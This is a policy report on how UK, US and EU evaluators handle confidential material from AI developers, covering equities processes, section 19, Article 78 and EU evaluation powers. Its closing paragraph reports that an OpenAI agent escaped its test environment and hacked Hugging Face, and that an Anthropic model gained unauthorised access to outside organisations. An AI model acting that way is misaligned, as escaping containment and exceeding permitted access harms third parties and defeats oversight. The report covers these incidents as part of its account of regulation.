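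### Should a government fix a flaw or use it?

A government that learns of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't know about can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, which leaves its own citizens exposed if someone else finds it. Britain and the United States both have formal processes for deciding which to do.

GCHQ runs the Equities Process, which decides whether Britain discloses a flaw or keeps it secret. IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers, says in *The Equities Process* that a flaw should be kept only for "a clear and overriding national security benefit". IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a process that starts from the presumption that disclosure is in the national interest. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies examines the flaw, and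 an Equity Board considers it, with representatives of other departments "as required". The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC and answers to its chief executive. The commissioner first oversaw the process at the request of GCHQ's director, and has had a statutory duty to do so since December 2022.

*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, welcomed the presumption that flaws should be disclosed. The obvious weakness of the process is that many of the people who decide whether to disclose a flaw work for organisations that could use it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, the NCSC's technical director argued in reply that if the NCSC were independent of GCHQ, other agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less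 say over what happened to them. This is a reasonable argument for including defenders in the decision, but it does not help a company that wants to keep its information away from the agencies altogether.

The American process has a broader scope. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies disclose flaws they discover unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. A review board weighs four sets of interests, which Fagan's *White House releases vulnerability equities policy and processes* lists as defence, intelligence and law enforcement operations, commerce, and international partnerships.

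Flaws that the US government learns about from outsiders can also enter the process. An earlier version of the process, set out in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), expressly included flaws disclosed by companies or foreign allies. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a duty in the later charter to "appropriately safeguard" information about flaws found by businesses, researchers and foreign governments. That means keeping the information from others, but the duty as quoted does not forbid the government to use it. The charter also allows agreements with companies and foreign partners that restrict disclosure, so a confidentiality clause meant to protect a developer could delay a warning to the maker of the faulty software.

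How these rules would apply to an AI test depends on who learns of the flaw. The American policy applies to departments and agencies generally, and CAISI belongs to a federal department. In Britain, IPCO defines the relevant flaws as those known to GCHQ. GCHQ has nothing to decide if AISI's testers report a flaw only to the software's maker, but it knows about the flaw if they first ask for advice from the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. A developer could reduce the risk considerably by getting AISI to agree to report such flaws to the maker immediately.

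#### Hundreds of flaws at a time

Governments designed these processes when finding a serious flaw took an expert weeks or months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, describes how quickly that changed. An AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024. For most of 2025, reported discoveries numbered in the ones or tens. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500, and Mythos has since found thousands.

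A committee that examines flaws one at a time would struggle with those numbers. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the American process has to change as a result. Keeping any single flaw secret is also less useful, because a rival with a similar model may soon find it. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects the stock of usable flaws to shrink as AI speeds up discovery.

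In the meantime, a list of unfixed flaws is extremely valuable. A Microsoft manager said the company's engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with what Mythos was finding. Until they fix the flaws and customers install the fixes, anyone with the list can attack the affected systems. An agency running short of secret flaws would have more reason than before to want early access to the model that finds them.

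Governments are now collecting such lists for defensive reasons. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which it hopes to centralise the work of identifying and fixing flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). This may speed up fixes, but the collection is also a target, and an agency that never misuses a developer's information may still fail to protect it. FCW noted in 2017 that outsiders had leaked or stolen some of the American government's hacking tools, and that criminal groups had then reused them. WannaCry, the attack that disrupted British hospitals that year, used a stolen NSA tool to spread.

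### The record of spying on allied companies

Governments have spied on companies in allied countries. A European Parliament committee that investigated ECHELON reported in 2001 that the five UKUSA countries ran a worldwide system for intercepting private and commercial messages. It found that American agencies intercepted detailed communications between companies, particularly when contracts were at stake, and that the agencies justified this as a way to detect bribery. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had acknowledged in 2000 that the United States spied on European companies for that reason. The committee saw a risk that the same material would be used to help American competitors. The American and British governments denied using it that way, and the committee did not prove that they had.

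Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, made two cases public in 2013. Brazilian television reported that the NSA had targeted the private network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, replied that American agencies collected economic information but did not steal trade secrets for American companies. Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company, through its engineers' computers. GCHQ would not discuss the operation but said its work was lawful. It appears to have wanted the calls and data passing through Belgacom's network rather than the company's business secrets.

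The official denials do not rule out a great deal of spying. A 2014 presidential directive barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, and a 2022 executive order repeated the rule. Both allowed agencies to collect trade secrets to protect national security. British law is looser in one respect, as GCHQ may act in the interests of the country's "economic well-being" where the actions or intentions of people abroad affect it.

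For an AI developer, the national security exception matters most. The US government is not allowed to collect a French company's training methods to help an American rival, but it could collect them to find out whether the French model is dangerous. The British government also has a commercial interest in AI. According to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), the reorganisation that moved AISI to the Cabinet Office also created a taskforce to promote growth from AI. A developer may therefore want clear rules about what AISI can tell officials who work on economic policy.

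In none of these cases did a government misuse access that a company had given it for testing. According to the reports, agencies got into the Petrobras and Belgacom networks without the owners' knowledge. A company that refuses to let AISI test its model is still exposed to that kind of spying. The cases also concern companies outside the Five Eyes, while AISI mostly tests American models. If British spies were caught stealing from OpenAI or Anthropic, they would endanger an alliance that GCHQ depends on. These cases are good evidence that allies will spy on companies when they think it worthwhile, but only weak evidence that they would use an AI evaluator to do it.

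OpenAI, Anthropic and the two institutes have not reported a leak to an intelligence service in their published accounts of their work together. They would be unlikely to report one even if it had happened, since all four want the partnerships to continue and a successful spy would leave little for them to notice. If AISI briefed the NCSC on a new model as part of its normal work, officials would not regard that as a leak, and the developer might never hear about it.

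## What promises of confidentiality can each government make?

Developers and evaluators can agree to strict confidentiality terms, but no government body can promise to ignore the law. AISI could sign a strict confidentiality agreement with a developer and still lawfully give the developer's material to GCHQ under a 2008 Act. American and European law have different strengths and gaps.

### United States

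The US government's main duty of confidentiality comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets, or confidential details of a company's operations, that they learn through their work. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act covers staff at both CAISI and the NSA, and it would protect a French developer as well as an American one.

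But the Act punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so it does more to deter leaks than to stop agencies from exchanging material as part of their official work. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

Anyone can request US federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where a company normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing. Agencies must also generally notify a company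 before they release material it has marked as confidential, so that it can object.

This exemption applies more clearly to the developer's documents than to CAISI's findings. A score that CAISI produced itself does not count as information from the company unless it reveals something the company supplied. Otherwise, CAISI would need other grounds for withholding the score, such as classification.

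#### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA designates these models for their advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

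The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access will misuse it), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A rule on use could matter most to a developer, since it could stop an agency from turning a test model into a working tool. However, the order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked would have to base a claim on a contract or another law.

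Officials finished the framework in August 2026 and gave it only to the companies taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its handling rules from people who had attended or heard about the briefings:

- the government would keep models in high-security environments;
- detailed logs would show who had access to them;
- "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review.

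It isn't clear whose employees the last rule covers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the rule restricts a company's internal use of its model and does nothing to protect the company's secrets. If it means government staff, it does protect against leaks. The logs would also be more useful if the developer or an independent inspector could read them, but the reports don't mention a right to do so.

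Axios reported that officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, so a developer cannot treat the NSA as an outsider that might later obtain its material. But officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release, which would expose less about unfinished work.

The order does not settle what the US government may send abroad. Developers and the government are to choose the trusted partners together, so developers have some say over early access to models but not necessarily over test findings. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed it as unresolved whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

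If the US government breaks a promise of confidentiality, a developer may be able to claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may have to pay for them if it discloses or uses them after explicitly guaranteeing confidentiality. This gives developers another reason to get a clear written promise, though compensation paid years later would not make the information secret again.

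### United Kingdom

Some British agreements with developers are public, but they are broad plans for cooperation. The science ministry, DSIT, published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company agreed to deepen its work with AISI, partly by sharing more technical information. A separate research memorandum, announced in AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, provides for shared access to data and ideas. AISI and the developers have not published the agreements that govern the handling of an unreleased model.

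The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), between the research organisation and DSIT's AI regulation team, shows one way such a document can deal with a breach. A serious breach by either side would immediately end or suspend the memorandum, which would stop further sharing but not repair the damage. The clauses on security incidents concern the government team's information and equipment, and a developer would want equivalent terms for its own material.

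A developer also needs to know which legal body it is making the agreement with. AISI is not a separate one. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice to suppliers, described AISI as a directorate of the ministry, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office. An agreement that allows sharing "within the department" could therefore cover many officials who have nothing to do with testing.

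English law imposes a duty of confidence even without a contract. Since *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), courts have asked whether the information is confidential in nature, whether the recipient received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it secret, and whether the recipient used it without permission. A private report on a flaw in a developer's safeguards would easily meet the first two conditions. A court can block a disclosure or award damages. A strong enough public interest in disclosure overrides the duty, as does a statute that permits the disclosure.

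#### Public requests and official secrets

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI. In DSIT's *Response* (2024), the ministry released part of the information requested about an AISI conference in San Francisco. The Act protects a developer's secrets better than conference plans. It exempts information from outsiders if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which they could sue. Another exemption covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest. A code of practice encourages officials to consult the company, but the company has no general right to veto a release.

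The Act is much less helpful to a developer trying to find out where its material has gone. It does not apply to the intelligence services, and other departments can refuse to confirm whether they hold information relating to those services. If a developer asked whether AISI had sent its report to GCHQ, the government could lawfully refuse to answer.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises certain damaging disclosures by officials and government contractors about security, intelligence, defence or international relations. It does not cover an ordinary commercial secret just because AISI holds it, and an official who passes material to GCHQ with lawful authority commits no offence under it. The National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, made it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power without authority, punishable by up to 14 years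 in prison. These laws deter spies and leakers but do not restrict routine information-sharing within government.

#### Section 19

Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* is the main weakness in a British promise of confidentiality. It allows anyone to disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for any of that service's functions. Despite the Act's title, the power is not limited to terrorism, and GCHQ's functions include both spying and advice on security.

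A disclosure under section 19 does not breach "any obligation of confidence" owed by the person making it, or "any other restriction" on disclosure, "however imposed". On a plain reading, these terms cover a nondisclosure clause in a contract between a developer and AISI. The section does not require anyone to get the developer's permission or tell it afterwards.

There are limits:

- the section permits disclosure but does not compel it, so AISI can refuse a request;
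- it covers only the three named services, not the Ministry of Defence, CAISI or a foreign intelligence agency;
- it does not authorise disclosures that contravene data protection law or that specified parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 prohibit;
- the heads of the services keep their existing legal duties to control what their staff obtain and disclose.

Data protection law gives a developer little protection, because a report on a filter's weaknesses may contain no personal data. AISI's freedom to refuse is more useful, and before handing anything over, a developer can ask who decides whether to refuse and on what grounds.

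Once a service has the information, it may use it for any of its other functions. If AISI shares material with the NCSC to get defensive advice, section 19 therefore does not prevent GCHQ from using it for spying. GCHQ may also pass it on for the proper discharge of its functions or for criminal proceedings. MI6 may pass information on for wider reasons, including the interests of national security. The official notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* confirm that onward disclosure on these grounds does not breach confidentiality either.

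The threshold for using the section can be low. HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, the British tax authority's manual for its staff, allows them to release information after "a basic explanation" of why a service needs it. Tax records normally have strong legal protection, so the threshold could also be low for information held by AISI, although AISI may apply a stricter test of its own.

A developer that suspects an intelligence service of acting unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that can hear secret evidence. But the developer must first have some reason to suspect this, and a transfer that meets the conditions of section 19 is lawful.

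Section 19 does not give AISI the same freedom to send material abroad. AISI must still respect its contracts and the general duty of confidence, and its agreements with foreign governments do not remove those duties. Under a memorandum signed in 2026, for example, Britain and Australia aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). AISI could probably tell its Australian counterpart that a type of attack is becoming easier, but sending a developer's confidential account of the attack could breach its duties.

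### European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the law that governs the testing, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, specifically including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it for its original purpose. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act.

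Commission officials also have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers information about companies and continues after officials leave their jobs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends both duties to the outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and may end the appointment if the expert fails to maintain them.

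The duty has exceptions. Article 78 refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects some disclosures by journalists and whistleblowers. The article also leaves in place the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information, issue warnings and supply evidence under national criminal law.

Article 78 has no equivalent of section 19, and the Commission has no intelligence service like GCHQ. But EU member states do have intelligence services, and confidential material can reach national authorities. Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these authorities can ask the AI Office for items from a developer's model documentation that they strictly need for their supervisory work. Article 78 still applies to the authorities, but whether they could have to help their own country's intelligence services may depend on national law, so a developer would have to check each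 country separately.

The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act set a clearer limit for one group of products. When the AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, it may use the information it collects under the new powers only for the purposes of the Act. This rule does not cover the Office's evaluations of the models themselves, for which developers have to rely on the general wording of Article 78.

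#### Sharing with countries outside the EU

Paragraph 5 of Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries, on several conditions:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it follows the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a regulatory authority;
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

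The paragraph does not require the developer's consent, or even notice. But AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is doubtful whether either could receive a developer's secrets on this basis. A British or American agency with regulatory powers would have a better case.

The European Commission has an arrangement with Singapore that covers information exchange and joint testing of general-purpose models. To send Singapore confidential material under paragraph 5, the Commission would also need guarantees of secrecy, like the commitments medicines regulators make to each other.

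#### Public access and remedies

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to see EU documents. The Commission must refuse access where disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It consults the company before deciding, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released.

The rules are more detailed once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it wants to disclose material that a company regards as confidential, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material, which gives the company a short time to go to court. If a company ignores a request to identify its secrets, the Commission may treat the material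 as not confidential.

During an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to disable logs of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the work. This stops the developer from watching a test and adjusting its behaviour, but it also removes evidence the developer could use to find out what an evaluator had copied.

If EU officials break their duty of confidentiality, a company can claim damages in the EU's courts. In one precedent, *Adams v Commission* (1985), the court ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, an informant. His former employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had identified him from documents that the Commission handed over. The court reduced the award because Adams was partly at fault.

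### One report, three possible transfers

Suppose an American developer sends AISI a report on an unfixed weakness in its filters against biological misuse. Their contract allows AISI to use the report only for testing and forbids sharing it without consent. Officials then consider sending it to CAISI, GCHQ and the AI Office.

| Transfer from AISI | What could permit it | What could prevent it | Would the developer know? |
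|---|---|---|---|
| To CAISI | The developer's consent | The contract and the duty of confidence | Yes, if AISI asks for consent as agreed |
| To GCHQ | Section 19, without consent | AISI's own refusal; rarely, data protection or surveillance law | Probably not |
| To the AI Office | The developer's consent | The contract and the duty of confidence | Yes, if AISI asks; otherwise perhaps only if the Office relies on the report |

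#### To CAISI

When the two institutes announced their 2024 partnership, AISI listed access to models among the things they would share. But their contracts with companies still apply, and section 19 does not override them here because CAISI is not a British intelligence service. AISI would have to ask the developer before sharing access with CAISI.

The answer might well be yes, since Anthropic and OpenAI have given both institutes details of their safeguards. If the contract did not mention sharing, AISI might argue that a developer working with both institutes had implicitly consented to it. The contract should therefore state whether sharing is allowed.

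In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act would protect the report from unauthorised disclosure, but CAISI staff might still want to discuss it with the other agencies in their national security taskforce, which include the NSA. By agreeing to one transfer, the developer might let its own government's intelligence officials learn of a weakness it had reported only to the British.

#### To GCHQ

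If AISI's staff want the NCSC's opinion on how serious the weakness is, section 19 allows them to send the report to GCHQ, even though the contract forbids it. AISI might ask the developer first, but section 19 does not require it to. A freedom of information request would be unlikely to reveal the transfer.

GCHQ could then share the report with the NSA if that served its proper functions. This is a serious weakness in the contract, because American officials could receive the report through the intelligence services even if the developer refused to let AISI send it to CAISI. Originator control would give Britain, but not the developer, a say over what the NSA did next.

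The public record does not show how often, if ever, AISI uses section 19 in this way.

#### To the AI Office

The AI Office might want the report because its work overlaps with AISI's. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers options for how the two bodies could work together, from full collaboration to separation. As with CAISI, AISI would need the developer's consent to share it, unless the danger were serious enough to justify disclosure in the public interest. The AI Office could instead use its own powers to demand information directly from the developer.

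Article 78 would protect the report from disclosure once it arrived in Brussels, but would not stop the AI Office from using it. The AI Office enforces the law, and could treat a weakness that the developer had volunteered to AISI as evidence of an infringement. The developer would have no right to see the Commission's file before the Commission issued preliminary findings. If those findings cited the report, the developer would be entitled to see it, subject to redactions. A developer might reasonably worry more about this transfer than about one to CAISI, even though European law requires more secrecy.

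### What can a contract add?

A contract cannot close the gap that section 19 creates, but it can settle many questions that the general law leaves open. A developer negotiating with AISI or CAISI could ask for:

- a limit on purpose, so that testers may use the material to evaluate the model and report flaws but not to advise on industrial policy;
- a list of the teams that may see the material, with the developer's consent needed for anyone else;
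- notice of any transfer that a law permits without consent, as soon as the evaluator can lawfully give it;
- a date for deleting the material, and written confirmation that the evaluator has done so;
- an audit of the evaluator's access logs, by the developer or by someone both sides trust;
- the right to suspend access if the evaluator shares material without consent.

The terms on notice and suspension are particularly useful in Britain, where a simple ban achieves little because section 19 prevents a disclosure to GCHQ from being a breach of confidence. A developer could argue that a duty to tell it afterwards and a right to stop supplying new material both survive section 19, because neither restricts the disclosure itself. The government might reply that telling the developer would harm national security, and a court could agree. A careful contract would allow for that, for example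 by letting the developer suspend access if AISI declines to confirm that no transfer has taken place.

Even if AISI deletes a report, its staff will remember a simple jailbreak, and its own findings may repeat the important details, so the contract should cover notes, summaries and test results as well as the original documents. Auditors can check which files people opened inside AISI, but not what happens to a copy that reaches GCHQ.

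A contract with AISI does not bind GCHQ's allies or the AI Office, which are not parties to it. It also cannot override a court order, a criminal investigation or a later Act of Parliament. CAISI cannot promise to withhold records that American freedom of information law requires it to release. A developer may have no contract to negotiate with the EU, because the Commission can set the conditions of access in a legal decision. The developer can explain its security concerns and challenge the decision in court, but it cannot insist on its own terms.

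A developer can enforce any of these promises only if it finds out about the breach and is willing to confront a government it wants to work with. Going to court could also draw attention to the secret. Refusing to share the next model is a simpler sanction. It works best in Britain, where the legal promise is weakest but AISI depends on voluntary access. It would work less well against the developer's home government, and hardly at all against the EU regulator.

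Outsiders cannot check whether developers have used that power. AISI and CAISI have not published their testing agreements with companies, and the White House has not released its framework. Governments could publish the standard clauses covering purpose, onward sharing, deletion and audit while keeping technical schedules secret. Each developer could then see whether it had accepted weaker terms than its rivals. AISI could also publish how it decides whether to use section 19.

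## What access can the EU AI Office demand?

Once a company has put a general-purpose model on the EU market, the AI Office can demand extensive access to it, including to its weights. The office's powers before release are much weaker. Developers must tell the Commission about their most advanced models while still building them, and the Commission can block a launch in an emergency, but the AI Act gives it no clear right to test an unreleased model.

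The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties as Mistral, a French developer.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the EU AI Act delayed the Commission's powers to enforce them (Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101) until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office relied on talks with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers to start with talks and reserves its formal powers for when talks aren't enough.

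### From a question to a fine

Formal action usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to check that the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

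If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It does not then have to show that a request for information has failed. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts can prompt such an investigation.

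Article 92 covers access through APIs, the interfaces that let software send requests to a model, and through other technical means "including source code". The European Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation of 20 July 2026, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include:

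- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure on which the developer hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has reported receiving this much access. The developer must also remove any technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection.

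Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to ask for the weights if ordinary prompts could answer its question. Each decision specifies the technical means of access, which need not include giving the Commission a copy of the weights. Article 92 gives source code only as an example of "further appropriate technical means", and weights fit that phrase easily. A developer might still object that the article does not mention weights, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements.

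#### Who carries out the evaluation?

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It has few people for this work. In July 2026 The Next Web counted 36 in the unit responsible for the new powers. Pisonero Hernández put the number working on AI safety across the office at 40 (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A deep evaluation would probably need outside experts.

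Many of these experts could come from the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in universities, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, and all have signed confidentiality declarations. The Commission can appoint panel members directly and find other experts through an open call.

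Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous year. These checks are meant to keep evaluators independent of AI companies. The regulation does not require independence from governments or intelligence services, though experts must declare their interests. A developer worried about spying would have to raise the matter itself. Developers can formally object to an expert, but only under the Act's criteria of expertise and independence from industry, and they have no veto.

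#### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that offer binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently refuses access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

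### Does any of this apply before release?

The main obstacle to access before release is the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 92 applies only to general-purpose AI models, so on a plain reading it does not cover prototypes. Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before release.

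Other parts of the rules apply earlier. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess the risks before release. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

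The power to stop a launch does not include a power to test the model, and the definition is clear. The Commission could still argue that its other powers must also start before release, because it can hardly judge whether to stop a launch without examining the model. In practice, it could also use the threat of a ban to get a developer to cooperate.

The AI Office has a better argument for access before release when a company updates a model that is already on the market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so Article 92 might cover a new version before its launch. This argument would not apply to a model trained from scratch.

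| What the Commission wants | Before release | After release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| To know that the model exists | The developer must notify it, if the model is among the most advanced | The same duty applies |
| Documents and answers | Mostly through talks; the reach of Article 91 is uncertain | Article 91 |
| To test the model | Only with the developer's agreement, except perhaps for updates | Article 92 |
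| To keep the model off the market | Interim measures in urgent cases | Article 93, or interim measures |

"Release" here means release in the EU. If a company launched a model first in the United States and kept it out of Europe, the AI Office would have no clear right to test it. A launch for selected partners is harder to classify. Supplying a model to a business in the EU can count as placing it on the market even if the business pays nothing, but supplying it only to American partners would not. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission declined in September to comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

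### What does the code of practice add?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance another way. Signing can also reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider commitments made under the code.

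Signatories to the code write a report on each of their most advanced models, covering its risks, the test results and the reasons for releasing it. They normally give the report to the AI Office by the time they launch the model, so it can arrive on launch day, too late for the Office to ask for changes before customers start using the model.

Signatories also agree to include independent external evaluators in their risk assessment. They are exempt in some cases, such as when the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or when they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, signatories should give independent evaluators free access for research, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. These commitments don't give the AI Office a role in the testing, so a developer could use a private organisation such as METR and never show the model to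 a European official before launch.

Under the code, signatories should give the AI Office the model report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American developer could therefore remove a passage that US law forbids it to share. Because the exception depends on a legal requirement, a request from the White House, like the one in September about British testing, would not be enough. The exception also applies to a document that companies supply under a voluntary code. Articles 91 and 92 contain no similar exception, so the Commission could still use its legal powers to demand the missing passage.

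### The talks over Mythos

The EU wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos models because of their hacking abilities, but for the first months it could only ask, because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. During that time, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said then that access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary from August.

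Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved partners in June. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had received access to the model and was testing it. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

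ENISA is an agency based in Greece, separate from the AI Office, that helps European countries and companies defend their networks. Anthropic agreed to give it Mythos 5 for testing, and could have refused without risking a fine under Article 101. An AI Office evaluation would instead have started with a formal request stating its legal basis and a deadline, and could have led to an order to change or withdraw the model.

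The agreement came less than six weeks after the Commission gained its powers, so the prospect of a formal demand may have helped bring it about. But the offer to ENISA came before the powers did, and Anthropic had its own reason to help defenders prepare for a model that finds software flaws. The public record doesn't show which mattered more. The agreement did not amount to pre-deployment testing, because the first partners already had the model.

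ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so a weakness ENISA finds could reach the regulator, just as a report from AISI could. A company that wants ENISA's findings used only for defence should get that limit in writing before the tests begin.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. His firm represents AI developers in the EU. He found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

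Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

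She would not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a developer ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second request instead of fining it immediately. The developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The AI Office can influence testing, without doing any itself, by asking companies about their external evaluators. If it learns that a company gave AISI a week with a model and a private tester two days, it can ask whether that was enough to meet the company's obligations. The Commission could also learn a good deal from the answers about the company's arrangements with the British and American governments. A developer whose contract with AISI is confidential might have to ask AISI before answering fully.

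Euronews reported in October that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in the summer (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

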